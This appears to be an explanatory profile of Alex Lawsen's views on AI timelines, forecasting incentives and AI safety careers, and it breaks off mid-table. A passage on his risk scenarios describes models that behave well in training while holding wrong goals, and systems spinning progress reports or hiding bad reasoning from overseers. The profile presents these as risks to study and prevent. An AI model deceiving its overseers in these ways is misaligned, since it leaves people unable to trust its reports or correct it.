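# Alex Lawsen on AI safety careers, forecasting and grantmaking

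## Alex Lawsen's work and the public record of his views

Alex Lawsen is a grantmaker who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, company policies and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. He is a senior program officer at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. He also sits on the board of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and gives advice on careers meant to do the most good. He used to be one of its career advisers, and before that he taught mathematics and physics.

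Both organisations have close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and act on the best ways to help others. Lawsen's public statements are mostly advice for people in or near that movement who worry about AI, and cover how to forecast its progress and how to choose a job in AI safety (the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm). Very little of this advice appears in formal papers; he gave it in interviews and forum threads over about six years, while working for at least two employers. The AI systems he was discussing changed a great deal in that time, so the date of a remark matters, as does his employer at the time.

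### From the classroom to grantmaking

Lawsen has a master's degree in physics from Oxford and taught at a specialist sixth-form college in London, for students aged about 16 to 18, according to Coefficient Giving's staff profile, *Alex Lawsen*. The profile gives no dates for the teaching, but he had left teaching by 28 February 2022, when 80,000 Hours released *Alex Lawsen on his advice for students* (2022), a podcast interview in which he appears as an adviser and former high school teacher.

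80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Its staff page, *Meet the team*, lists career advisers alongside people who run a job board, headhunt for employers, and make podcasts and videos. Advisers talk one to one with people who want to do good through their work and try to improve their plans. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Lawsen said he spent much of the job responding to what people told him and less of it explaining ideas in the abstract. By then he managed all of the organisation's advisers.

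A career adviser sees far more career plans than most managers do, and can notice when people repeat the same error. But the people advised have mostly read the same website, and nobody can see how their careers would have gone without the call. Lawsen acknowledged the first problem. He said that the patterns he had noticed were unusually common among people who resembled those his team advised, and that some of them might need the opposite of the usual advice.

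In August 2023 he moved to Open Philanthropy to work on AI governance. The funder began as a project inside GiveWell, a nonprofit that searches for unusually cost-effective charities, and later became independent. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, in a rebrand mentioned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The organisation recommended $650 million in grants in 2024 and more than $4 billion since its formation, according to its November 2025 job advert, *Senior Generalist Roles on our Global Catastrophic Risks Team*.

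A program officer, or grantmaker, handles one subject for a funder and recommends where the money should go. Some of the work is reading responses to a request for proposals, which is a funder's public call for applications on a stated subject. A forum post by a grantmaker, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how grantmakers often reshape these proposals. Former grantees also apply for renewals, and the grantmaker urges the best of them to expand. When the field lacks something and nobody has sent in a good application to provide it, the grantmaker looks for a founder and helps that person start the project from nothing. The post gives a credible scorecard of AI companies as an example of such a gap. Grantmakers who work this way are partly creating the field they judge, which matters when they describe what the field needs.

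Lawsen's titles have risen steadily in seniority since 2023. In May 2025 he was a senior program associate. The November 2025 advert was for an associate program officer to report to him, and it listed him on the AI Governance and Policy team, which then had eleven people. He worked from London, mainly on information security, which includes preventing the theft of trained AI models; capability evaluations, which test what an AI system can do; and frontier AI safety frameworks, the policies in which a company sets out what it will do if its models become dangerous.

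At some point in the following year he changed teams. His profile in mid-November 2026 gives his post as senior program officer in Short Timelines Special Projects, with a focus on AI company governance, and he appears to hold it still. (The staff page at 80,000 Hours describes him more loosely, as working on AI governance.)

The "AGI" in the team's name stands for artificial general intelligence, which is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. A person's timelines are the probabilities they give to different arrival dates for AGI. For example, someone might give a 20% chance that it arrives within three years, a 50% chance that it arrives within ten, and a 15% chance that it arrives after 2060 or never. Timelines are short when much of the probability falls in the next few years.

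Claire Zabel leads the team, which looks for projects that would help most if transformative AI (AI that changes the world on something like the scale of the Industrial Revolution) comes soon (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). A scholarship that produces a researcher in six years does little good if the decisive systems arrive in three, so a funder that takes the three-year case seriously needs some projects in its portfolio that produce results within that time. Lawsen's work on the team is weaker evidence of his own forecast than it might seem, because a person who gave short timelines only a 15% chance could still think the work badly neglected and take the job.

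### The ties between his employer and 80,000 Hours

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists it as the only donor in the top bracket, over £20 million, with gifts in every year from 2017 to 2026 except 2021. All donors together had given about £45 million by January 2026.

Open Philanthropy's own list of grants allows a closer estimate. It includes thirteen grants to 80,000 Hours, totalling about $39.4 million. At $1.30 to the pound, that is about £30 million, roughly two thirds of all the money 80,000 Hours had received. The estimate is rough because the exchange rate varied over those years and the list stops in 2025. Four of the thirteen grants, worth $15.95 million in total, came after Lawsen joined Open Philanthropy.

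All thirteen came from the programme for "capacity building" in global catastrophic risks, which pays to bring people and organisations into that work. Zabel ran that programme from 2018 to 2024. Lawsen himself has worked in AI governance and is now on her special projects team.

Most of the money predates his board seat. 80,000 Hours announced in May 2025, in its running forum thread *80000_Hours's Quick takes* (2023), that it had separated from its parent organisation, Effective Ventures, and had new boards. It also said that it had recently sharpened its focus on careers that help AI go well, which brought its mission closer to Lawsen's day job. Lawsen joined the board that oversees its main operations, where he is one of five directors. Another is Anna Weldon, formerly director of internal operations at Coefficient Giving.

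If 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving both say that AI safety needs more people of some kind, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be, because they share money, staff and directors. Open Philanthropy was already funding 80,000 Hours while Lawsen was an adviser there, so the tie predates his change of jobs. These connections don't make his advice wrong, and funders' staff often sit on the boards of charities.

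### Where he has set out his views

The oldest part of the record is a thread of short notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Lawsen started it on 2 November 2019 under the name "alexrjl", which he later changed to his full name. He may still have been teaching at the time. In the first note of *alex lawsen (previously alexrjl)'s Quick takes*, Lawsen (2019) wrote that if there are climate tipping points ahead, cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide today is probably worth more than cutting one later, and that somebody should work out by how much.

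Three days later he explained how he had begun giving to charity. He reasoned that there must be some sum so small that he would not notice its absence, so he was obliged to give at least that much. He settled on £1 a month, promised himself never to cancel the donation, and reviewed the amount from time to time. By the time he wrote the note, he was giving far more. He also set himself the task of checking whether recommending this to others might backfire by letting people feel they had done their duty with a pound.

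In October 2020 Lawsen considered betting on the US presidential election with the money he planned to donate over the next six months. If he won, the charities would get the winnings, and if he lost, they would get nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds imply a 65% chance for a candidate whose chance the bettor puts at 85%. A £100 stake pays about £154 if it wins and is worth about £131 on average, so a donor who cares only about the average total reaching charity should take the bet. Lawsen placed his bets, and on 7 November he congratulated three recipients on their winnings. One win is weak evidence that his probabilities were good, since a bet with a 65% chance would win most of the time anyway.

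AI first appears in the public record of Lawsen's views in February 2021, when he complained that readers of David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth had paid far too little attention to what happens when the model includes finite resources. For growth to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of resources, output per unit of resource has to rise without limit. Lawsen thought it somewhat likely that this output would hit a ceiling before space travel added much to the stock. He sketched one way this could go badly, in which AI systems well short of AGI come to make most of the decisions at several large companies, and the companies then race each other for the remaining resources.

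Another user, Daniel Eth, replied that even expanding into space would only postpone the problem, because nothing travels faster than light. Lawsen gave the geometric argument. A sphere whose radius grows at a constant speed *v* has a volume of (4/3)π*v*³*t*³ after time *t*, so its volume grows at a rate of 4π*v*³*t*². That rate rises with the square of time, so exponential growth eventually exceeds it. Lawsen accepted Eth's point but still expected the ceiling on efficiency to limit growth first.

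In a note from October 2022, when he was an adviser, Lawsen suggested that effective altruist fellowships should offer guaranteed places in early autumn, because consulting and finance firms make their offers early and students feel pressure to accept. In September 2023, about a month into his job at Open Philanthropy, he was annoyed by the standard of debate on the forum. He thought presenting one side and openly saying so was better than answering only the weak counterarguments, which was still better than misstating what an opponent had said.

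Lawsen has also commented under other people's posts. In *All of alex lawsen's Comments + Replies*, he recommends job openings, including one working with him. In those recommendations, it is hard to tell whether he is writing as a private forum user or recruiting for his employer.

Lawsen argues at greater length in interviews. The main one on forecasting is *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress* (Trazzi, 2022), an episode of the podcast The Inside View from 2 September 2022. Lawsen was then an adviser at 80,000 Hours and had released an introduction to forecasting, according to the accompanying forum post of the same title. Much of the interview is about two ways of making a forecast. One starts from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. To guess how long a bill will take to pass, for example, a forecaster would look up how long earlier bills took. The other uses an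 inside view, which is a judgement based on one's own model of how the thing works. For the bill, that would mean asking who has the votes and what they want in return.

His fullest career advice is in the 2023 interview with Luisa Rodriguez on 80k After Hours, a second podcast from 80,000 Hours. It covers ten mistakes people make when trying to do good with their careers. Lawsen was still managing the advisers when they recorded it, so it reflects his views as an adviser, although he had become a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy by the time it came out.

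Personal fit, meaning how well a person's abilities and motivation suit a particular job, comes up throughout. This kind of advice also commonly refers to career capital, the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that make later work more useful, and replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same good if you did not take the job. If you would do 100 units of good in a job and the runner-up would do 80, taking it directly adds only 20. The total effect also depends on what each of you would have done instead.

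Lawsen's newsletter, Speculative Decoding, dates from his time at Open Philanthropy and is named after a technique for making language models produce text faster. Reletter's directory entry, *Speculative Decoding*, lists 22 issues and gives the subjects as AI, management, forecasting and whatever else is on his mind. One issue, *Four (and a half) Frames for Thinking About Ownership* (Lawsen, April 2025), is about taking responsibility for work that comes with no instructions. Another grew out of a talk to colleagues about using language models in jobs that involve no coding. His biography there mentions poker, teaching and forecasting, and attributes his views to a monkey in place of the usual disclaimer about employers.

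Lawsen also wrote in the newsletter about a joke of his that unexpectedly went viral. In June 2025 he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a satirical reply to a paper by Apple researchers, listing "C. Opus" among the authors. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, pointed out that the reply contained some real objections to the Apple paper, including that one of the problems set for the AI models was impossible to solve. Lawsen had thought the satire was obvious, but a researcher in the field then told him that conference reviewers regularly see serious submissions of about the same quality.

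## Forecasting AI progress

In his public remarks on AI forecasting, Lawsen has said much more about how to make forecasts and how they go wrong than about when he thinks AGI will arrive.

### Calibration

Lawsen made a series of YouTube videos introducing forecasting to beginners, and his 2022 interview, *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, discusses calibration training. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. People can practise on trivia by answering fifty questions, writing down how sure they are of each answer, and then checking how many of the answers they marked 90% were right. If only 70% were, they were overconfident, as most people are, and should lower their numbers.

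A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Someone who says 50% to every statement in a quiz where half the statements are true is perfectly calibrated, but their answers don't help anyone tell which statements are true. Calibration skill also carries over imperfectly to forecasting AGI. People can learn from hundreds of trivia answers how often they are right when they say "90%", but nobody has hundreds of old forecasts about world-changing technologies to check.

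### Timelines as distributions

In December 2022 a forum user named Simeon posted advice on how AI governance strategy should depend on whether your timeline is 5 to 10 years or 15 to 20. Lawsen objected in a comment that having "a timeline" rather than a distribution was close to indefensible when people are this uncertain. People quote a median (the year by which they put the chance of AGI at 50%) or a mode (the single most likely year), and he wasn't sure they reliably told the two apart. Someone who gives AGI a 6% chance in every year until it arrives, for example, has a mode of next year but a median about eleven years away.

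He also thought small disagreements about the median mattered less than people assume. Moving the median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular date by only a few percentage points (at most 6, if the forecaster puts no more than 3% on any single year). He preferred to ask which strategies will have helped if AGI arrives in 2030, a question that people with very different medians can discuss.

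His main worry was what he called "plays for variance", gambles that make both very good and very bad results more likely. Suppose a campaign does 10 units of good if AGI arrives by 2030 and 5 units of harm if it doesn't, because it uses up goodwill needed later. To someone whose timeline is simply "2029", the campaign is worth 10. To someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2030, it is worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5 = −1.25. Lawsen thought that even people whose median date for AGI was much earlier than his should usually turn such gambles down. He also raised the unilateralist's curse, the problem that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone.

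The same campaign is worth running if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above one in three, so a lot depends on how bad the losses are if AGI comes later, and Lawsen gave no figures for those. Simeon agreed that large funders should hedge across the whole range of timelines and that high-variance strategies don't suit everyone. But he thought people in AI governance were already too averse to risk and so neglected actions that would help a lot if AGI came soon.

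Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a related calculation in a rough research note, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Its researchers weigh the probability of each scenario against its "leverage", the expected impact of a given strategy if that scenario comes true. If short timelines have a probability of 25%, work that helps only in that case must do three times as much good there to match work that helps only in the other 75%.

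### Quiet weeks

Shortly before interviewing Lawsen, Michaël Trazzi had talked to Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, about updating "all the way". On one reading, this means that someone who has moved their forecast four times in the same direction should become very confident now instead of waiting for a fifth piece of news. Lawsen thought this was a mistake, though he wasn't sure it was Leahy's view.

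Everybody hears about a striking AI result, but no headline reports the lack of one. Ideally, Lawsen said, you would make a tiny update towards slower progress on every day that nothing happens, and a large update towards faster progress every few weeks or months when something does. People tend to make the large updates and forget the small ones. The faster you expect progress to be, the more a quiet week should count as evidence against your view.

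Some invented numbers make the size of the error clear. Suppose that a big result comes in 20% of weeks if progress is fast and in 10% of weeks if it is slow, and that you start out thinking the two equally likely. Over ten weeks you see one big result. It doubles the odds in favour of "fast", since 0.2/0.1 = 2. Each quiet week multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, which hardly seems worth writing down. But there were nine quiet weeks:

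odds = 2 × (0.8/0.9)⁹ ≈ 2 × 0.35 ≈ 0.69

Odds of 0.69 to 1 are a probability of about 41%, so the ten weeks should leave you slightly less confident in fast progress than at the start. Someone who counted only the big result would estimate 67%. With these numbers, it takes about six quiet weeks to cancel one big result. Two big results in the ten weeks would have put the probability at 61%.

This is correct as probability theory, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as a big result. If people raise their standard as they get used to progress, they will count some weeks as quiet even though the results would have astonished them two years earlier. Companies also choose when to publish, so they may have made a lot of progress in a month when they announced little.

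### Crowd forecasts and their incentives

Another way to avoid overreacting to news is to check a crowd's forecast. Metaculus is a website where people submit probabilities and can see the combined forecast. In 2022 its median date for AGI moved earlier after a run of impressive results, including DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM language models. One possible explanation was that the publicity had drawn in excited newcomers, whose forecasts shifted the median even though no existing forecaster had changed their mind.

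Lawsen suggested checking this by looking only at people who had already forecast on the question, an idea he credited to a friend. Their median had fallen too, so the shift wasn't just a change in who was forecasting. This doesn't show that they were right to move, because they had all read the same news as everyone else and may have been making the mistake of forgetting the quiet weeks.

Crowds do have a good record on shorter-term questions. Metaculus' *Why Forecasting?* cites a contest on the events of 2023 in which only three of more than 3,300 entrants beat the site's combined forecast. This is Metaculus' own account of its record, and the questions were all answered within a year.

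Lawsen had been looking at how crowd forecasts go wrong since at least 2020, when he and Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, published a forum post about bad incentives in forecasting competitions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) divided the faults into reward specification problems, where the score measures something other than what the organiser wants, and principal-agent problems, where the forecasters have aims of their own. It noted a partial similarity to the problem of aligning AI systems. Lawsen's affiliation on the paper is Kings Maths School, so he was probably still teaching.

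Many platforms use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between your probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If you think an event has a 60% chance and say so, your expected score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and any other forecast would make it worse. Forecasters call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

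Suppose the organiser offers a single prize for the best score on that one question, and the other entrants have given answers from 55% to 65%. Your honest 60% cannot win, because the person at 65% beats you if the event happens and the person at 55% beats you if it doesn't. If you say 70% instead, you win whenever the event happens, which you think is 60% of the time. Your expected score worsens only from 0.24 to 0.25. One reader of the 2020 post had won a bank's mock investment contest in much the same way, by buying the most volatile thing available.

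Sempere and Lawsen suggested replacing top prizes with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. Too few extra tickets for good scores would give entrants little reason to work hard, and too many would bring back the original problem. Another remedy is to ask more questions, so that a reckless entrant is very unlikely to be lucky on enough of them. A commenter from Metaculus thought that more than 20 would probably do. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues later proved, in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, that adding questions, however many, does not by itself make contestants truthful.

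Besides the problems with prizes, forecasters who care about their average score have an incentive to avoid hard questions. Even a forecaster who knows that an event's probability is exactly *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), so someone who averages 0.16 should expect to worsen their average by answering any question where *p* is between 20% and 80%. (The rule of thumb in the post gives 40% to 60% for this case, which is too narrow.) Competitors also have a reason to keep useful information to themselves. Lawsen and Sempere also thought that, under Metaculus's points system at the time, someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community median on every question.

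A developer at Cultivate Labs, which builds forecasting platforms, replied that its usual scoring system deals with several of these problems. It scores forecasters relative to the crowd, so skipping a question or copying the crowd earns nothing, and people gain by forecasting on questions where they think the crowd is wrong. In the developer's experience, getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem. Lawsen answered that someone who correctly agrees with the crowd makes its forecast more robust and should earn some points for it. He added that a forecaster with evidence against the crowd would still want to keep it secret. Sempere objected that the system barely rewards better forecasts of unlikely disasters. For example, correcting the crowd from 3% to nearly 0% on the failure of China's Three Gorges Dam earns almost no points, although the difference matters a great deal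 to people downstream.

Prize money probably has little influence on forecasts of AGI. Delay seems a more serious problem, since forecasters may wait decades for a score and have little to gain from correcting a careless median forecast. The LessWrong topic page *forecasting and prediction* criticizes forecasting sites for asking more often whether something will happen than what would follow if it did. A median date for AGI has the same weakness, since it doesn't show what anyone should do about AGI.

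### Trends and growth models

Sceptics about AGI sometimes argue from reference classes. They say most things carry on roughly as they are, so anyone who predicts an upheaval within a few decades bears a heavy burden of proof. Lawsen thought a strong reply was that if things carry on as normal, the curves that describe them should continue smoothly, and that if you extend enough of them, "you get really weird behavior pretty quickly".

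David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth, which came up in Lawsen's early forum notes, is a good example. Leaving out its random shocks, its core is an equation of the form

d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^(1+*b*)

where *Y* is world output and *a* and *b* are constants. If *b* is zero, output grows at a fixed percentage rate. If *b* is above zero, the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the doublings took 40 years, then 20, then 10 and so on, the total would never pass 80 years, and output would be infinite by then.

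Growth has to slow before that, and Lawsen complained in 2021 that readers had paid too little attention to finite resources. In the replies to Lawsen, Max Daniel agreed that growth must eventually become polynomial (rising with some fixed power of time, such as its square). The only exceptions he saw were that physicists are fundamentally wrong or that some odd theory of value makes slowly growing resources worth exponentially more. He also said that many people in AI safety already worried about companies wasting resources in a race, and had given it a fair amount of thought. But a limit on resources shows only that growth must slow eventually, so it has little bearing on the next thirty years unless the limit is close.

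Lawsen didn't think growth models could support a confident date either. He thought they were a good enough reason to watch the next few decades carefully, but that going further required a "gears level" model, one that describes the working parts. He pointed out that some people predict AGI by 2050 from what they know about AI, and then add that the economy will grow extremely fast afterwards. Their growth forecast depends on their AI forecast, so it can't be independent evidence for it.

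### Building an inside view of the risks

Lawsen's most detailed public attempt at an inside view of AI risk is an April 2023 LessWrong post, *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, which he took to mean a catastrophe that plausibly kills at least 90% of people.) He suggested that people working on alignment should have in mind a concrete scenario they are trying to prevent. He offered five and ranked them by how embarrassed humanity should be if each one happened.

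| Scenario | What happens | How embarrassing |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Models make scientific knowledge easy to get, developers fail to block dangerous uses, and someone carries out a catastrophic attack | Excruciating: "we weren't even trying" |
| Dangerous characters | A model imitating an angry or malicious person does serious harm, after society has laughed off many small cases | About the same |
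| Failed oversight | People hand control to systems that look fine in normal times and can't take it back | On the level of climate change |
| Deceptive alignment | A model with the wrong goal behaves well in training because it understands its situation | Not terribly |
| Sudden self-improvement | Capabilities leap far beyond what safety methods can handle | Hardly at all, if people had made a serious effort |

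The ranking rests on three ideas. People sometimes fail to solve easy problems on the first try. Somebody can miss a thing that is obvious to nearly everyone else. And where one person's mistake is enough for a catastrophe, the mistake has to be obvious to everyone in a position to make it. If twenty developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding a fatal error, and their errors are independent, the chance that all twenty avoid it is about 36%.

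He gave most space to failed oversight, which can happen without the AI scheming. Companies might use AI to pursue short-term profit until they use up resources that humans need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. Or a shock such as a war might put many systems in unfamiliar conditions, where they all fail at once while their human overseers are distracted. By then, switching the systems off might be as hard as giving up fossil fuels, and anyone who did so alone would lose to less careful competitors. His biggest reason for pessimism was that it would be very hard to tell what was going on, because even a system with no plan for world domination could put an optimistic spin on a progress report.

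Writing out a scenario like this forces you to say which step you doubt. If one reader rejects the idea that companies would hand over control, and another accepts it but denies that the systems would be hard to switch off, they know where they disagree. Lawsen hoped people would use the scenario this way, including to find disagreements with their own earlier views. He contrasted his approach with Joe Carlsmith's well-known report on AI risk, which breaks one story of disaster into a series of claims that must all be true. That method can miss disasters that happen in other ways.

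Embarrassment is a poor guide to probability, though, and people choosing what to work on need probabilities. When readers asked for them in the comments, Lawsen replied that he planned to produce some, including conditional ones such as the chance that one scenario ends in disaster if an earlier one turns out not to be a problem. He also expected the objection that it is undignified to work on easy problems when the hard ones will kill you later, and answered with the analogy that a tightrope walker crossing the Grand Canyon should still check the knots.

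### Written reasoning and later timelines

In the failed-oversight scenario, models reason "out loud" in writing, and nobody finds strong evidence of a plan to deceive in that reasoning. Lawsen had warned in 2022 that selection pressure on written reasoning would hide important information. If developers favour models whose reasoning looks good, they may end up with models that leave the bad parts out, and overseers would then be relying on text that had been selected to reassure them. Lawsen later regretted framing the warning so sensationally.

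Lawsen's views on timelines are hard to test, because in 2022 he committed only to a broad distribution and to watching the next few decades closely. Forecasts have shortened since then. "Long" timelines used to mean that AGI was more than thirty years away and now often mean ten to twenty years, while "short" has come to mean two to five.

Experts still disagree about AI's impact by a factor of 1,000, according to the summary of Robert Wiblin's 80,000 Hours interview with Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Cotra told Wiblin that she expected AI to automate AI research in the early 2030s, with very fast progress afterwards. She had also noticed that people's views on AI risk correlate closely with how much they expect AI to speed up science and technology.

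The choice of milestone matters more as AGI gets closer. Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* compares AGI to a cloud, which has a clear enough outline from a distance but turns to mist as you enter it. A *Nature* article in February 2026 had already argued that the best existing systems count as AGI. The essay uses a more demanding milestone, AI that changes civilisation dramatically, for example by making half of all people permanently unemployable.

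Individual forecasters are often less certain than their reputations suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI very soon, has given an 80% interval of 2027 to after 2050 for one set of capabilities. Lawsen was asking for this kind of forecast in 2022. It is also hard to prove wrong, because AGI arriving in either 2029 or 2049 would fall within the interval.

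## Choosing and testing a career in AI safety

Lawsen advises people to list career options by how well they suit them, test the most promising one, favour learning early on, apply for jobs without guessing who would otherwise get them, and then commit for a fixed period. Most of this comes from 80k After Hours' *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make* (6 September 2023). He based the advice on what he had noticed in advising calls and cited no data on how people's careers turned out. He ended by telling listeners not to adopt his conclusions without evaluating them.

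### Fit before rank

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Lawsen said that technical AI safety research was at the top of the organization's career ranking. Some readers of the ranking conclude that they have to do this research, and some who are badly suited to it conclude that they have nothing to offer. Lawsen said that what someone contributes depends much more on how well a job suits them than on which job is best on average. Suppose an average person does 10 units of good a year in research and 7 in operations. Someone half as effective as average at research, but 50% better than average at operations, would do 5 units in research and 10.5 in operations.

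He expected these differences to be large, especially in technical work. Plenty of people are fairly good at maths and programming, but there is a shortage of people who are excellent at one particular job. He gives the example of a very fast programmer who tries to become a philosopher after hearing that the really valuable work is solving the whole alignment problem from first principles.

Lawsen had written about a related mistake while he was an adviser, in 80,000 Hours' *Know what you're optimising for* (2022). People often pick an option because it looks fairly good for several reasons. In one invented case, a student likes an internship in healthcare data science because it would teach her machine learning and might also help people with heart disease. If the machine learning matters most, and interns mainly clean data, she might learn more from a project with a good mentor. If she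 mainly needs the pay to spend the summer near her friends, she could apply for a grant. Only one option in sixteen is above the median on four unrelated criteria, so people who insist on all four may find only one option that isn't very good.

He also thought that people with unusual preferences should look at jobs that are very good in some ways and bad in others. If most people value pay and interest equally and you care three times as much about interest, your best prospects are fascinating jobs that pay badly, since fewer people compete for them. This works less well within AI safety, where other applicants tend to share your preferences. It also doesn't work when the things you care about multiply instead of adding up. For example, burnout can ruin everything else you do, and Lawsen worried that his own essay would make it more likely.

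### Tests that can fail

Lawsen says you are testing an option properly if you can describe a result that would make you conclude it isn't working. People avoid such results because failing hurts. For example, someone who wants to be a writer might draft occasionally, post something under a pseudonym every six months, and after two years still have no idea how good they are. Lawsen did much the same with exams. He prepared less than his classmates, so he could always believe he would have done astonishingly well if he had tried.

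Lawsen preferred to test a career with a short sprint, planned in advance. He liked a version from a forum post on biosecurity careers, in which you spend ten hours over a weekend summarising part of the field, then send the report to people who can judge it. You also find out whether you'd want to spend your weeks that way. You can learn that a subject interests you by reading about it for a couple of hours a week, but you won't learn whether to change career, even after six months. To set a criterion for success, he borrowed a sentence from teaching, "I'll know I'm doing this well because…", which you complete with something measurable.

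Lawsen thought people should count a job as a success only if they excel at it and enjoy it, because settling for one that goes fine may keep them from finding a better one. People who never feel that they excel should give more weight to what managers and colleagues tell them. Testing a career by working alone for a weekend can also be misleading, as his interviewer Luisa Rodriguez pointed out, because someone who struggles to stay motivated alone might do well at research under a manager. Lawsen thought anyone without a fallback they trusted should arrange one before trying something ambitious.

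Job applications are also a test, but people misread the results. Lawsen described a typical advisee who had applied for four very competitive jobs, reached the final round for two and the second-to-last round for the other two, and decided they couldn't succeed in the field. He thought that person should have applied for more jobs, and more ambitious ones. In a healthy set of applications, fewer than half get past each stage.

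If 40% of applications pass each of four stages, and the results are independent, about one in 39 leads to an offer. Twenty applications would then produce no offer about 60% of the time, but all twenty would fail at the first stage less than once in 25,000 tries. How far you get is therefore much better evidence than whether you get an offer. Five first-round rejections in a row would happen about 8% of the time, and in that case Lawsen advised having someone check your CV for silly errors and continuing to apply. After about twenty applications that go nowhere, it may be time to stop trying to enter that field for now, though he said the right number varies a lot by field.

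### Learning before immediate impact

Young effective altruists often ask what would do the most good right now. Lawsen compared them to a lottery winner who gives away £1 million at £1,000 a year. The winner should plan for the whole million, even if that means spending some of it on researching where to give the rest.

Lawsen had seen several students who were doing very well at computer science, perhaps with a paper or two published, but who put most of their energy into running an effective altruism group they disliked. He thought they should hand the group to someone keener and get really good at AI.

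Lawsen gave particular weight to mentors. An excellent manager could justify taking a job that was quite a bit worse in other respects. A research student might do better with a supervisor whose students reliably flourish than with one who shares the student's exact interest. Since effective altruism is small and its members are often young, many of the best mentors are outside it.

People resist this advice partly because taking a prestigious job with good training looks selfish. They have learned to be wary of "suspicious convergence", where what you already wanted to do also turns out to be best for the world. Lawsen once commented that many people need that warning, and the rest need a warning against taking it too far.

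Some people make the opposite mistake and never stop preparing. One advisee called themself "an option value addict", a phrase Lawsen repeated in his 80,000 Hours essay. The less likely you are to use an option, the less it is worth keeping open. Someone who will never work in government doesn't need to keep a spotless social media record in case they run for office.

### Replaceability

The idea of replaceability came into 80,000 Hours' advice through examples like medicine. Medical schools have a fixed number of places, so if you don't go, somebody slightly worse at entrance exams becomes a doctor instead. Lawsen thought people were wrong to apply this reasoning to jobs where most of the strong candidates care about the same problem.

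The value of taking a job depends partly on what the runner-up would do instead. Suppose you would do 100 units of good in the job, the runner-up would do 80 in it, and you would do 50 in your next-best job. If the runner-up's alternative is worth 60, the two of you do 160 units in total if you take the job and 130 if you decline. Comparing only the 20 units you add over the runner-up with the 50 you would do elsewhere would wrongly favor declining. Taking the job is better as long as the runner-up's alternative is worth more than 30, which may not hold where there are few good jobs and rejected candidates leave the field.

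The gap between the top two candidates can also be large, particularly in jobs that need several skills at once. In some fields it even tends to grow with the number of applicants, because the best people are so far ahead. Applicants know little about their competitors, while the hiring manager can compare them all. So Lawsen's rule was to apply for the jobs where you think you'd do the most good and take the best one you are offered.

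Lawsen makes an exception for someone with two job offers that seem about equally good for them and for the world. They can ask both employers how hard the job would be to fill without them. If one has three other strong candidates and the other has searched for nine months without finding anyone else good enough, they should join the second. He acknowledged that this relies on both employers being equally open.

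### Committing for a fixed period

Lawsen advised people to stay with their choice for a set period and look at alternatives only when that period ends. He compared this to rowing, where you face backwards. You can row hard for a minute and then stop to check the map, but you'll barely move if you try to hold the map while you row. People who keep looking for something better have less energy for their current job, even if they never switch.

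He treated the commitment as a strong default. Someone with an exceptional offer could still try to persuade him to reconsider early, but it would be hard. A commitment of a couple of years seemed about right for people some way into their careers. A beginner might think for a day, try something for a week, and then decide whether to give it another three weeks.

Lawsen thought the time spent purely on researching an option should rarely reach 20% of the time spent doing it, and should usually be much less. He thought it was reasonable that Rodriguez had once taken a month to decide on a twelve-month role, which is about 8%. He also suggested deciding in advance how much research to do, because otherwise you may carry on until you feel certain, which might never happen.

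For a hard decision, Lawsen recommends writing out your reasoning in a shared document and asking a few people to comment. They might include a friend who will notice motivated reasoning, someone with relevant expertise, and someone who will be encouraging. Writing the document is often the most helpful part, since you may find that two options aren't mutually exclusive. He advises against sending a spreadsheet because it leaves out too much of the reasoning, although he once found a severe mistake in one.

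### Training when AGI may be close

Lawsen thought timelines to AGI would have to be "really, really, really short" before people should give up training in favor of immediate impact, even though AGI might arrive before they finish. He gave an example, with odds he said he had made up, in which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years and a 50% chance of arriving in the twenty years after that. Ten years of preparation could still be worthwhile, he said, if it made you useful enough in the later cases to compensate for missing the earlier ones.

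He didn't say how much more useful. Assume that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time within each window, and that work stops counting when it does. If you start now, you get an average of 5 years of work in the early case and 20 in the late one:

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5 years

If you train for ten years, you get none in the early case and an average of 10 in the late one:

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 years

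Training is the better choice only if it makes each later year of work more than 12.5/5 = 2.5 times as useful. If the chance of AGI within ten years is 90%, the expected years of work are 6.5 without training and 1 with it, so the threshold rises to 6.5. Shorter training needs a much smaller gain in usefulness to be worthwhile.

| Length of training | Threshold if AGI within ten years is 50% likely | Threshold if it is 90% likely |
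|---|---|---|
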